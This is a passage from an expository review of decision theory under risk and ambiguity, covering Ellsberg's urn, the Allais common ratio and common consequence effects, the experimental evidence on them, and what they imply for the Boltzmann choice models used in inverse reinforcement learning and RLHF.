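# Human choice under ambiguity and the learning of preferences from behaviour

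## What must be assumed about people to learn their preferences from uncertain choices?

A preference learner is an algorithm that infers what a person wants from their choices, comparisons or demonstrations. It returns a utility function or reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good that person considers it. Economists fit such functions to data on purchases and bets, and AI researchers fit them to demonstrations given to robots and to people's judgements of chatbot answers. To infer preferences from this data, both need a model of how a person with given preferences chooses. Where outcomes are uncertain, most preference learners use a model in which people maximise expected utility but sometimes make mistakes.

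A single purchase shows how much an inference about preferences depends on the assumed model of choice. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian paradigm*, a couple, both seventy-year-old smokers, receive an offer of additional insurance against heart disease and look up their ten-year risk on several websites. Suppose that only money matters and that three websites give risks of 10, 14 and 30 per cent. Suppose also that the disease would cost the couple $5,000 of their $10,000 savings, that full cover costs $1,000, and that they buy it.

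On its own, the purchase tells a learner little, because it could reflect the couple's beliefs, their utility, their attitude to uncertainty or an error. People who care only about the average amount of money they end up with should buy whenever the risk exceeds 20 per cent, so the couple may think this way and believe the highest figure, 30 per cent. They may instead average the three figures to 18 per cent and buy because a dollar matters more to them when they have less money. With logarithmic utility, a textbook way to model this, the threshold falls to about 15 per cent. They might also care only about average money, hold no settled belief, and judge each option by the least favourable of the three figures. Or they may believe the risk is 18 per cent, care only about average money, and misread the premium.

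The explanations predict different choices next. If the same policy covers a loss that everyone knows has an 18 per cent probability, a couple with logarithmic utility will still buy it, but a couple who care about average money, and who bought the first policy only because they assumed the worst figure for the probability of loss, will decline.

More data of the same kind need not reveal what a person prefers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's rewards, beliefs and degree of patience together determine behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't uniquely identify all three without further restrictions. Researchers therefore have to hold something fixed. For instance, they can reasonably assume that a professional tennis player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they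 can then recover what servers believe about where to aim. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, noted that bets also reflect both beliefs and tastes, and described the standard solution. If a person's choices obey certain axioms, an observer can separate the two by picking the right bets.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The vocabulary comes largely from the statistician Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of everything in the world that is relevant to the decision. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each possible state. In the insurance case, the states are "disease" and "no disease". The act of buying leaves $9,000 in both states, while not buying leaves $5,000 if there is disease and $10,000 if there is not. A prior is the probability distribution over the states that the person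 holds before any evidence from the choice at hand.

People face risk when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, and ambiguity when they don't know some of those probabilities. Ellsberg, who established the term "ambiguity" in the field, wrote that it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. Three websites that disagree, for example, can create ambiguity.

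Under risk, an option is a lottery p that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Subjective expected utility applies the same rule to acts and takes the probabilities from the chooser's own single prior P. For an act f that gives outcome f(s) in state s,

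SEU(f) = Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s))

and the person weakly prefers f to g exactly when SEU(f) ≥ SEU(g).

Both formulas commit people to something testable. Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q". The independence axiom requires that, for any third lottery r and any λ above 0 and up to 1,

p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1−λ)r ≽ λq + (1−λ)r.

In words, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $120 must still prefer it when a coin flip first decides whether they get the option they chose. Expected utility implies this because the third option adds the same term, (1−λ)EU(r), to both sides, and it cancels. The two best-known violations are the common ratio effect, in which people take more risk when both winning probabilities shrink by the same factor, and the common consequence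 effect, in which they take more risk when a worse outcome replaces one that both options share.

For acts, the corresponding condition is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy without knowing. The formal version is Savage's second postulate, P2. Let fEh stand for the act that gives the outcomes of f if event E happens and those of h if it does not. Then for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E,

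fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Under Savage's postulate P2, a person's preference between two acts does not depend on the outcomes in states where both acts give the same result. Almost all decision theorists now use "the sure-thing principle" to mean P2. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage's informal principle was broader than P2, since he also used it to motivate another postulate, P3, under which the ranking of two outcomes stays the same whichever event they depend on. When the probabilities are known, P2 becomes a form of the independence axiom.

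Savage distinguished two ways of reading such postulates. He used them as a standard of consistency for checking his own decisions. They can also be read as predictions of how people behave, which he thought "crude and shallow" but useful in suitably limited domains. A preference learner depends on the predictive reading. Whether people ought to obey P2 may not matter for the algorithm, but if they do not in fact obey it, the separation of beliefs from utilities no longer holds.

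### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg looked for circumstances in which people would break the postulates deliberately. His clearest example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
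|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each preference makes sense on its own. Bet I has a known one-third probability of winning, while bet II's probability could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Bet IV has a known two-thirds probability, while bet III's could be anywhere from one third to one.

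No single prior produces both choices. Set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, and let P(R), P(B) and P(Y) be the person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. The preference for I over II requires

P(R) > P(B).

The preference for IV over III requires P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y), and so

P(B) > P(R).

That is a contradiction, and no change to the utility function can remove it, because the proof assumes nothing about the person except that they prefer $100 to nothing. The proof does not use the fact that a third of the balls are red. The pattern also violates P2 directly, because III and IV are I and II with the yellow payoff changed from $0 to $100 in both.

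An observer who infers this person's beliefs from the bets would conclude that they think red is more likely than black and also that "not red" is more likely than "not black", which is a contradiction. Ellsberg concluded that such choices reveal no probabilities for black or yellow, not even a ranking. People weren't looking only at the worst payoff either, since all four bets have the same worst payoff and the same best one. Ellsberg suggested that people respond to how much they trust their own estimates of the likelihoods, as well as to how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem.

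Ellsberg also tried the choices on colleagues who knew the axioms well. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said they would. Others broke them, some "cheerfully", and a number still wanted to keep their choices after thinking through the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last asked him.

### The choice rule that learners assume

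Since nobody is perfectly consistent, a learner needs a rule that tolerates slips. The usual one is the logit rule, which AI researchers mostly call the Boltzmann rule. If U(a) is the expected utility (or expected reward) of option a, the probability that a person picks a from a set A is

Pr(a | A) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)), with the sum over every option b in A.

With only two options this becomes

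Pr(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(a) − U(b)])),

so the better option wins more often as the utility gap grows. At β = 1, a gap of one unit gives the better option 73 per cent of the choices and a gap of three units gives it 95. The parameter β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how sharply people respond. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity they always optimise, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains.

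*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this choice rule for a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. The rule is the maximum-entropy distribution for such a person, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner starts with a probability for each candidate utility function and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that function would have made the observed choice. Choices cannot fix β and the scale of utility separately, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward that the researcher knows in advance, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

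One of the rule's two main uses is in inverse reinforcement learning, where a person demonstrates a task, such as driving a car, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the demonstration nearly optimal. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from an unstated menu of everything the person could have done. Many algorithms apply the rule step by step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes a version in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q*), where Q* is the total discounted reward that the person can expect after taking the action and behaving optimally from then on. Q* is an expected utility, so using it requires an assumption about the person's beliefs.

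The other use is learning from pairwise comparisons. A person sees two robot movements or two chatbot answers and picks one, and the two-option formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such picks into a reward function. Developers fine-tune language models this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A comparison between two finished texts contains no explicit gamble, so the axioms for uncertain choice matter most where the options themselves have uncertain outcomes, as in driving or medical advice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard model, and explains that with a fixed β, every departure from the reward function counts as uniform noise.

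Suppose that a person facing Ellsberg's urn has a single prior and chooses by the logit rule, and let q be the probability that she picks I over II. The utility gap between IV and III is the negative of the gap between I and II, so she picks IV over III with probability 1 − q. If her slips in the two choices are independent, she shows the usual pattern, I together with IV, with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than one in four. She shows the reverse pattern, II together with III, with the same probability. Noise around a single prior therefore predicts that the two inconsistent patterns are equally common for any prior and any β, both for one person and for a group of such people. Ellsberg reported that the reverse pattern was rarer, which this model does not predict.

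### Evidence from paid choices

His report was informal, though. He had asked people about imaginary bets "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", as he wrote of a similar problem with two urns, and he said that testing the predictive power of the axioms called for controlled experiments. In an incentivised experiment, the experimenter carries out at least one of each participant's choices and pays the result, so participants can lose real money by choosing against their preferences. A person who answers an imaginary question loses nothing by answering carelessly or giving the answer that sounds clever. Savage wanted preference to be settled by decisions between acts rather than by "introspective questions", and paid choices come closest to that. They are also closer to most of what a preference learner observes, which is people acting with something at stake.

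Paying participants for their choices has limits. Laboratory stakes are usually small, and experimenters often pay for only one choice, picked at random. This method reveals preferences without distortion only if participants treat each choice as though it were the only one, and someone who violates the independence axiom may not.

How well expected utility describes people's choices may depend on whether they know the probabilities. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, observe that most inverse reinforcement learning makes the even narrower assumption that people minimise expected cost. They also criticise expected utility because it describes risky choices poorly and doesn't distinguish known from unknown probabilities. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, compared choices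 under known and unknown probabilities directly. In one experiment, 154 people divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion, like the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. In a companion experiment, participants knew that all three probabilities were one third. Expected utility fitted about equally well in both, but there was more room for rival models to improve on it when some probabilities were unknown.

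Learning preferences from uncertain choices raises two empirical questions. When people know the probabilities and money is at stake, how often do they violate the independence axiom, and can random error alone explain the violations? When they do not know some of the probabilities, do they still choose as if they held a single prior, or does another rule describe their choices better?

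## How often do paid choices show the common ratio and common consequence effects?

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the two standard tests of the independence axiom in 1953, as thought experiments with prizes of up to 500 million francs. Researchers have since run versions of both with thousands of people, often for real money. Many participants violate the axiom, but how many do, and in which direction, depends heavily on the probabilities and prizes the experimenter picks.

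### The two problems

The usual version of the common ratio problem comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979). It consists of two choices, as does Allais's common consequence problem, which is stated here in dollars.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first choice | A: $3,000 for sure | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Common ratio, second choice | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |
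| Common consequence, first choice | A: $1 million for sure | B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Common consequence, second choice | C: 11% chance of $1 million | D: 10% chance of $5 million |

In the common ratio problem, C and D are the same as A and B except that the chances of winning are multiplied by 0.25. In the common consequence problem, A and B share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, which C and D replace with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. The typical violation in both problems is to choose A and then D.

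Expected utility rules this out. Set u($0) = 0. In the common ratio problem, someone who prefers A to B has

u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000), and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25·u($3,000) > 0.2·u($4,000),

which is a preference for C over D. In the common consequence problem, a preference for A over B means

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m), and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives

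0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m),

which is again a preference for C over D. Neither derivation depends on the shape of the utility function, so even an extreme dislike of risk cannot explain A followed by D. Choosing B and then C violates the axiom as well, and researchers call this the reverse effect. Careless answers will produce some of each pattern, so experimenters usually report an effect only when significantly more participants choose A and D than choose B and C.

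### Results across published experiments

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-examined the original data from published tests of the common consequence problem. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, did the same for the common ratio problem and compared the two results. In their counts, a "design" is one set of prizes, probabilities and procedures.

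| | Common ratio | Common consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 39 | 29 |
| Designs | 143 | 81 |
| Observations | 14,909 | 8,947 |
| Designs with the standard effect | 59.4% | 46.9% |
| Designs with no effect | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 10.5% | 19.8% |

Selective publication probably did not distort the common ratio figures much. Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that many of the articles were about something else, such as smoking, household decisions or politicians' choices, and included the common ratio problem only in passing.

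The percentages count designs, though, and are a poor guide to how many people violate the axiom. When the psychologist George Wu gave 206 students the $3,000 and $4,000 problem with imaginary money, 74 showed the effect, 6 showed its reverse, and the other 126 chose consistently. In a large study by Huck and Müller (2012), the common consequence effect was statistically significant in every treatment, including a laboratory one with small payments in which only six of 74 people violated the axiom in either direction. Blavatskyy and colleagues consider a theory that explains nine people out of ten "remarkably successful", and object that others might still cite such a study as evidence of a robust paradox.

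The choice of problems also inflates the totals. About a third of the common ratio designs used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and about four in ten of the common consequence designs used Allais's. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and subtracted the share of participants with the reverse pattern from the share with the standard one. For the common ratio problem, the difference was 30 percentage points at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points at others. For the common consequence problem, it was 17 points at Allais's probabilities and minus 3 points at others, meaning the effect was slightly reversed on average.

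### What strengthens, weakens or reverses the effects

Blavatskyy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how features of an experiment's design change the probability that a participant shows the common ratio pattern. The common ratio itself mattered most. Each 0.1 reduction in the ratio raised the probability by about 5 percentage points, so replacing the typical ratio of 0.25 with Allais's original 0.01 would add about 13 points.

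In one paid experiment in their dataset, by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, the common ratio effect became more frequent as the ratio fell. In each problem, 137 people chose between $30 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $40, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities multiplied by the ratio. The effect appeared in 24 people at a ratio of 0.75, 36 at 0.5, 54 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.05. No more than five people showed the reverse at any ratio.

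Presentation made a large difference too. In the regression, describing the options as simple probabilities adds about 21 points compared with describing them as frequencies or as lotteries with several stages. Leland and colleagues also gave participants the same four problems in a format that the reanalysis classes as frequencies, and the numbers who showed the effect fell to 3, 6, 11 and 41. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that these formats make the problems easier, which would reduce violations caused by confusion. They report the same difference for the common consequence effect.

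Both effects are also more likely when the middle prize is close to the top prize. In the common ratio regression, raising the sure prize from half to three quarters of the top prize adds about 4 points. An earlier paid experiment by Blavatskyy (2010) found a much stronger influence. With a top prize of $40 and a sure prize of $35, 14 of 93 participants showed the standard effect and 6 showed the reverse. With a sure prize of $15, 5 showed the standard effect and 31 showed the reverse.

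The evidence on real payment is harder to interpret. Common ratio violations are slightly more frequent with larger imaginary prizes and less frequent with larger real ones. Multiplying a real prize by about 2.7 lowers the probability by 5 points, but this estimate is no longer statistically significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues allow for likely similarities among results from the same country. Paid designs also start from a higher level in the regression. Taken together, the estimates imply that paid choices show slightly more of the effect than imaginary ones when the top prize is below roughly $43 in 2010 dollars, and less of it above that. Payment makes almost no difference at $34, the median top prize in paid designs.

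Showing that real money eliminates the common ratio effect would therefore require evidence from large prizes, which experimenters have almost never paid. The highest prizes in the data were all hypothetical. Shrinking Allais's prizes to affordable amounts changes the problem. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) paid 80 people to choose between $5 for sure and a 98 per cent chance of $25, and then between versions with a hundredth of those probabilities. Seventy-one took the risk both times, two showed the common ratio effect and six showed the reverse. Hardly anyone turns down the 98 per cent chance when the prizes are this small, but many people might hesitate at the same odds with millions at stake.

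Tests of the common consequence effect with small real prizes first appeared at the end of the 1980s, after experiments with imaginary fortunes had convinced most researchers that the effect was robust. Conlisk (1989) gave 236 people Allais's problem with imaginary money, and 44 per cent showed the effect while 7 per cent showed the reverse. His small paid pilot found almost no violations. But small paid prizes do not always remove the effect. Starmer and Sugden (1991) paid 160 people, with a top prize worth about $26, and 36 per cent showed the effect while 9 per cent showed the reverse.

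The common consequence effect can reverse, depending on how the riskier option redistributes probability. In Allais's first choice, switching from A to B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from $1 million, ten to $5 million and one to nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. These chances look nearly the same, so people may choose the bigger prize. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the reverse effect is likely when the riskier option splits the probability evenly between the highest prize and nothing.

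### Probability weighting

The best-known explanation of both effects is that people do not take probabilities at face value. In rank-dependent utility, a person orders the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, and values a lottery by

RDU = Σᵢ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)]·u(xᵢ).

The function w distorts the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The weight on each outcome is the amount by which w rises when that outcome's probability is added to the total probability of all better outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) uses this rule for gains, which it measures from a reference point such as a person's current wealth. Their original prospect theory (1979) distorted each probability separately. Source theory, a model of ambiguity, extends the idea to unknown probabilities.

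Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

w(q) = q^γ / [q^γ + (1 − q)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 this is expected utility. They suggested a value of roughly 0.6, at which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the common ratio problem, w(0.8) is then about 0.60. If utility equals the amount of money, B is worth about $2,400, and the person takes the sure $3,000. After dividing both probabilities by four, w(0.25) is about 0.29 and w(0.2) about 0.26, so C is worth about $870 and D about $1,040, and the person switches to the riskier option.

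The function also gives extra weight to certainty, which produces the common consequence effect. Raising the chance of winning from 99 to 100 per cent adds about 0.09 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds less than 0.01. Removing the 1 per cent chance of winning nothing therefore matters far more in Allais's first choice than an extra percentage point's chance of winning does in his second.

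When γ is in its usual range, both versions of prospect theory predict the common ratio and common consequence effects at every combination of probabilities in problems of this kind. Most experiments could not test this prediction because they used only one or two combinations and studied the two effects separately.

### Linking the two problems

A single set of five options can contain both problems. Chew and MacCrimmon noted this connection in 1979, and McGranaghan and colleagues based a large experiment on it. The options are defined by a high prize H, a middle prize M, and two numbers p and r between 0 and 1.

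| Option | General form | Example with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | M for sure | $27 for sure |
| B | H with probability p | 90% chance of $35 |
| B′ | H with probability pr, M with probability 1 − r | 9% chance of $35, 90% chance of $27 |
| C | M with probability r | 10% chance of $27 |
| D | H with probability pr | 9% chance of $35 |

The choices between A and B and between C and D form a common ratio problem with ratio r. Replacing B with B′ gives a common consequence problem, in which r is the probability moved away from the middle prize and p is the fraction of it that goes to the high prize. Kahneman and Tversky's problem has p = 0.8 and r = 0.25, and Allais's has p ≈ 0.91 and r = 0.11.

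B′ is also a mixture of A and B, giving the person B with probability r and A otherwise. The independence axiom implies that a mixture is never better than both of the options it combines, so someone who is indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between A and B′. A person who prefers B′ to both A and B has a preference for mixtures.

The researchers recruited 2,102 people aged 18 to 31 through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and tested 20 combinations of p and r. Each person faced four of these. For each one, they stated how large H had to be for the riskier option to be exactly as good as the safer one. They did so by working down a list of prizes in one-dollar steps and marking where they would switch. Call the answers h(AB), h(AB′) and h(CD). A higher answer means that the person demands more for taking the risk, and three differences measure the effects:

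common ratio: h(AB) − h(CD)

common consequence: h(AB′) − h(CD)

mixture: h(AB) − h(AB′)

Expected utility predicts that all three differences are zero. The third difference equals the first minus the second, so anyone with a common ratio effect and a reversed common consequence effect must like mixtures. The researchers repeated the questions and used separate answers for each measure, so that a mistake in one answer would not create a false link between the effects.

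Participants received $5, and a randomly selected one in five also received a bonus, averaging $15.76, that depended on one of their 46 decisions. Each answer had about a 1 in 230 chance of affecting a person's pay, which is a fairly weak incentive to think hard about it.

The table gives the average differences in dollars for some of the combinations. The first three rows are close to the classic problems.

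| p | r | Common ratio | Common consequence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.00 | 1.39 | 3.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.22 | 3.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 6.26 | 2.93 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.57 | −3.65 | 8.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.68 | −10.60 | 11.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.85 | −7.83 | 6.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.92 | −1.31 | −1.34 |
| All observations | | 2.74 | −1.72 | 4.07 |

Both standard effects appear near the classic problems. Even there the common consequence effect is small, and its average is not significantly different from zero at p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the closest match to Allais's probabilities. The common ratio effect depends mainly on r and disappears when r is large. The common consequence effect depends mainly on p and reverses when p is low, consistent with the reversals found in earlier experiments with evenly split probabilities. The preference for mixtures grows as either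 p or r falls.

The reversal is strongest at p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, where M is $9. To give up a sure $9 for a 30 per cent chance of a prize, participants wanted a prize of about $37 on average. They wanted only about $24 to give up the sure $9 for B′, which offers a 90 per cent chance of $9 and a 3 per cent chance of the prize. With that prize, B′ is worth about $8.83 on average, slightly less than the sure $9. In the choice between C and D, they wanted a prize of about $33.

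Prospect theory predicts the opposite. Choosing B′ over A lowers the chance of winning something from 100 to 93 per cent, and choosing D over C lowers it from 10 to 3 per cent. With γ = 0.6, the first drop reduces the total weight by about 0.25 and the second by about 0.08. People should therefore demand a much larger prize for B′ than for D, but they demanded a smaller one. With this weighting function, neither version of prospect theory can produce a common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures together, whatever the value of γ. Leading models of loss aversion and disappointment aversion cannot either.

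A more flexible weighting function improves the fit of cumulative prospect theory only a little. McGranaghan and colleagues let the function bend freely at several points and fitted the theory to the 60 average valuations, three for each combination of p and r. The fitted model explained 25 per cent of the variation in these valuations.

### Choosing and pricing

All 224 designs in the two reanalyses asked people to choose between options. The valuations in the linked experiment are a form of pricing, which does not always give the same results as choice. In an earlier study of the common ratio problem with valuations (2024), the same team found no systematic effect. The direction and size of the effect depended on the probabilities, especially the ratio.

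Participants in the linked experiment also made 24 ordinary choices, which matched rows in the lists they had already filled in. On average, the choices followed the same pattern as the valuations. The net share with the common ratio effect was 17 percentage points at combinations close to Kahneman and Tversky's, compared with 10 points at other combinations. The net share with the common consequence effect was 8 points at the combination closest to Allais's, compared with minus 7 points at other combinations. The net share with the mixture effect averaged 16 points.

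A person's valuations also predicted their choices, but not perfectly. McGranaghan and colleagues found more common ratio and mixture effects in the choices than the valuations implied, and fewer common consequence effects. Lists of prices may pull people's answers towards the middle. Pairs of choices can show an effect even when people have no underlying preference for it, if they make more errors in one choice than in the other. The researchers therefore relied mainly on valuations. The same person can appear to depart from expected utility by different amounts, depending on whether a preference learner uses data on choices or prices.

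The agreement on average was partly by design, because the researchers used pilot data to pick high prizes at which errors in the choices would roughly cancel out. Most earlier experiments did not do this.

### Upside potential

Since no leading model fitted their results, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed a new one. They suggest that a person first decides which outcomes count as winning, and then cares both about the chance of winning something and about how good the winnings are. For a lottery X that gives outcome xᵢ with probability qᵢ,

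U(X) = Σ qᵢu(xᵢ) + (Σ_W qᵢ) · (Σ_W qᵢg(xᵢ)),

where Σ_W adds up only the winning outcomes and g gives the value of each win. The first term is ordinary expected utility. The second multiplies the total probability of winning by the expected value of the winnings, which they call upside potential.

An example from their data shows why such a person can like mixtures. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, participants were on average indifferent between $15 for sure and an even chance of $38. The mixture B′ then gives an 80 per cent chance of $15 and a 10 per cent chance of $38. Suppose that u(x) = x and g(x) = λx. The two original options are worth 15 + 15λ and 19 + 9.5λ, which are equal at about 25.9 when λ is about 0.73. B′ pays $15.80 on average and wins something 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth 15.8 + 0.9 × 15.8λ, or about 26.1. It is worth more than the sure $15 because the chance of the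 larger prize raises the average payoff, while most of the chance of winning remains.

Scaling down the probabilities by a factor r multiplies the first term by r and the second by r². The second term makes the person cautious here, so they take more risk as it shrinks relative to the first, which produces the common ratio effect.

With a straight-line g, the model still predicts a standard common consequence effect in this example, but participants showed the reverse. To fit such cases, the researchers let g curve. Their estimated g is S-shaped, getting steeper across small prizes and flatter across large ones. With five parameters, this model explained 76 per cent of the variation in the average valuations, about three times as much as the flexible version of prospect theory.

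That comparison gives the new model an advantage, since its authors built it after seeing the results and tested it on the same data. They call it a first attempt and list several limitations. The experiment had only four different middle prizes, which leaves much of the shape of g uncertain. Any positive amount naturally counts as a win in these choice problems, but the model does not define a win for other problems. People may also care in a similar way about the chance of losing. A $30 prize might feel like a large win in this experiment but a trivial one if all the other prizes were ten times larger. Some experiments have also found a common ratio effect between options with equal average payoffs, which the model can match only if u itself implies risk seeking.

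Other evidence also suggests that people like mixtures, but it is not conclusive. In several experiments, people who faced the same choice several times deliberately picked different options, as if they wanted to randomise. A learner that assumes the logit rule would treat this variation as error. However, these designs cannot reveal a dislike of mixtures, and older direct tests found violations in both directions.

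### Differences between people

Results varied widely around the averages. Each of the three measured effects can be positive, zero or negative, so there are 27 possible patterns. The most common pattern combined a common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. The standard common ratio and common consequence effects appeared together in 21 per cent of observations, and in only 29 per cent even when the problems were close to the classic ones.

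Some of this variation is noise. Participants answered some questions twice, so McGranaghan and colleagues could estimate how much of it reflected stable differences in preferences. These differences explained 61 per cent of the variation in h(AB), 58 per cent in h(AB′) and 48 per cent in h(CD). They explained less of the variation in the effects themselves, at 31 per cent for the common ratio and common consequence measures and 25 per cent for the mixture measure. The difference between two answers contains the errors in both, so a single pair of answers is a poor guide to how one person departs from expected utility.

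The researchers then simulated what the patterns would look like without noise, on the assumption that preferences follow a normal distribution. Four patterns made up 73 per cent of the simulated preferences:

- a common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures
- both standard effects and a liking for mixtures
- both standard effects and a dislike of mixtures
- both effects reversed and a liking for mixtures

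A person's attitude to risk partly predicts which pattern they show. Among observations in which the person was estimated to be risk-averse in the choice between A and B, 69 per cent showed a common ratio effect. Among those in which the person was risk-seeking, 55 per cent showed the reverse effect.

Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Risk and Rationality*, used a statistical model to sort people into types by their choices in common ratio and common consequence problems. They found three groups of broadly similar size. The first mainly distorted probabilities, as prospect theory describes. The second mainly compared the options with each other, so the value of an option depended on what else was available. The third came close to expected utility. A learner that fits one probability weighting function to everyone's choices would misdescribe the second group, whose violations of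 expected utility have another cause, and the third, which needs no weighting function.

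## Are these effects preferences or noise?

People often change their answers when they face the same risky choice again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students each choice eleven times, and every student was inconsistent at least once. A test of the independence axiom therefore has to separate real changes in preference from random variation. Economists disagree about how to do this for the common ratio effect, because someone who maximises expected utility but makes random errors can appear to show it.

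### How random error can imitate the effect

Consider a person who maximises expected utility, chooses by the logit rule and faces Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem. She prefers A, the sure $3,000, to B, the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Suppose that the gap between their expected utilities, multiplied by β, is 1.2. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the gap by four, so the gap between C and D is 0.3. Her choice probabilities are then

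Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77

Pr(C over D) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

Her preferences are the same in both problems. She picks the safer option less often in the second because the difference in value between the options is smaller, while her random errors are as large as before.

If her errors in the two choices are independent, she picks A and D 33 per cent of the time and B and C 13 per cent of the time. In a study of 100 such people, about 33 would show the standard effect and 13 the reverse. That difference is statistically significant, so the experimenter would report a common ratio effect even though everyone has expected-utility preferences.

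The direction of this false effect depends on which option people prefer. Someone with a gap of 1.2 in favour of B picks A 23 per cent of the time and C 43 per cent of the time, which looks like the reverse effect. Random error could therefore help explain Blavatskyy's 2010 experiment, where violations were mostly standard when the sure amount was $35 and mostly reverse when it was $15.

But under the logit rule, a person never chooses her less preferred option more than half the time. She picks C more often than D, however small the gap between them. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 80 per cent of participants chose A and 65 per cent chose D. A single expected-utility maximiser with logit errors could not have those choice probabilities.

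### Random errors or random tastes

The logit rule is an additive random utility model. It gives a person one fixed utility function and adds a separate random error to the value of each option. In random expected utility, which Gul and Pesendorfer set out in 2006, the person's utility function varies slightly and randomly from one occasion to the next, perhaps because her mood has changed. Each time, she maximises its expected value without error.

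The two models make different predictions about the common ratio problem. Under random expected utility, the person obeys the independence axiom on every occasion, so whatever her utility function is at the time, she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers C to D. If she picks A 77 per cent of the time, she also picks C 77 per cent of the time. This holds for any distribution of utility functions, and for a group of people whose tastes differ. Under this model, a difference between the shares of A and C choices is therefore evidence against expected utility.

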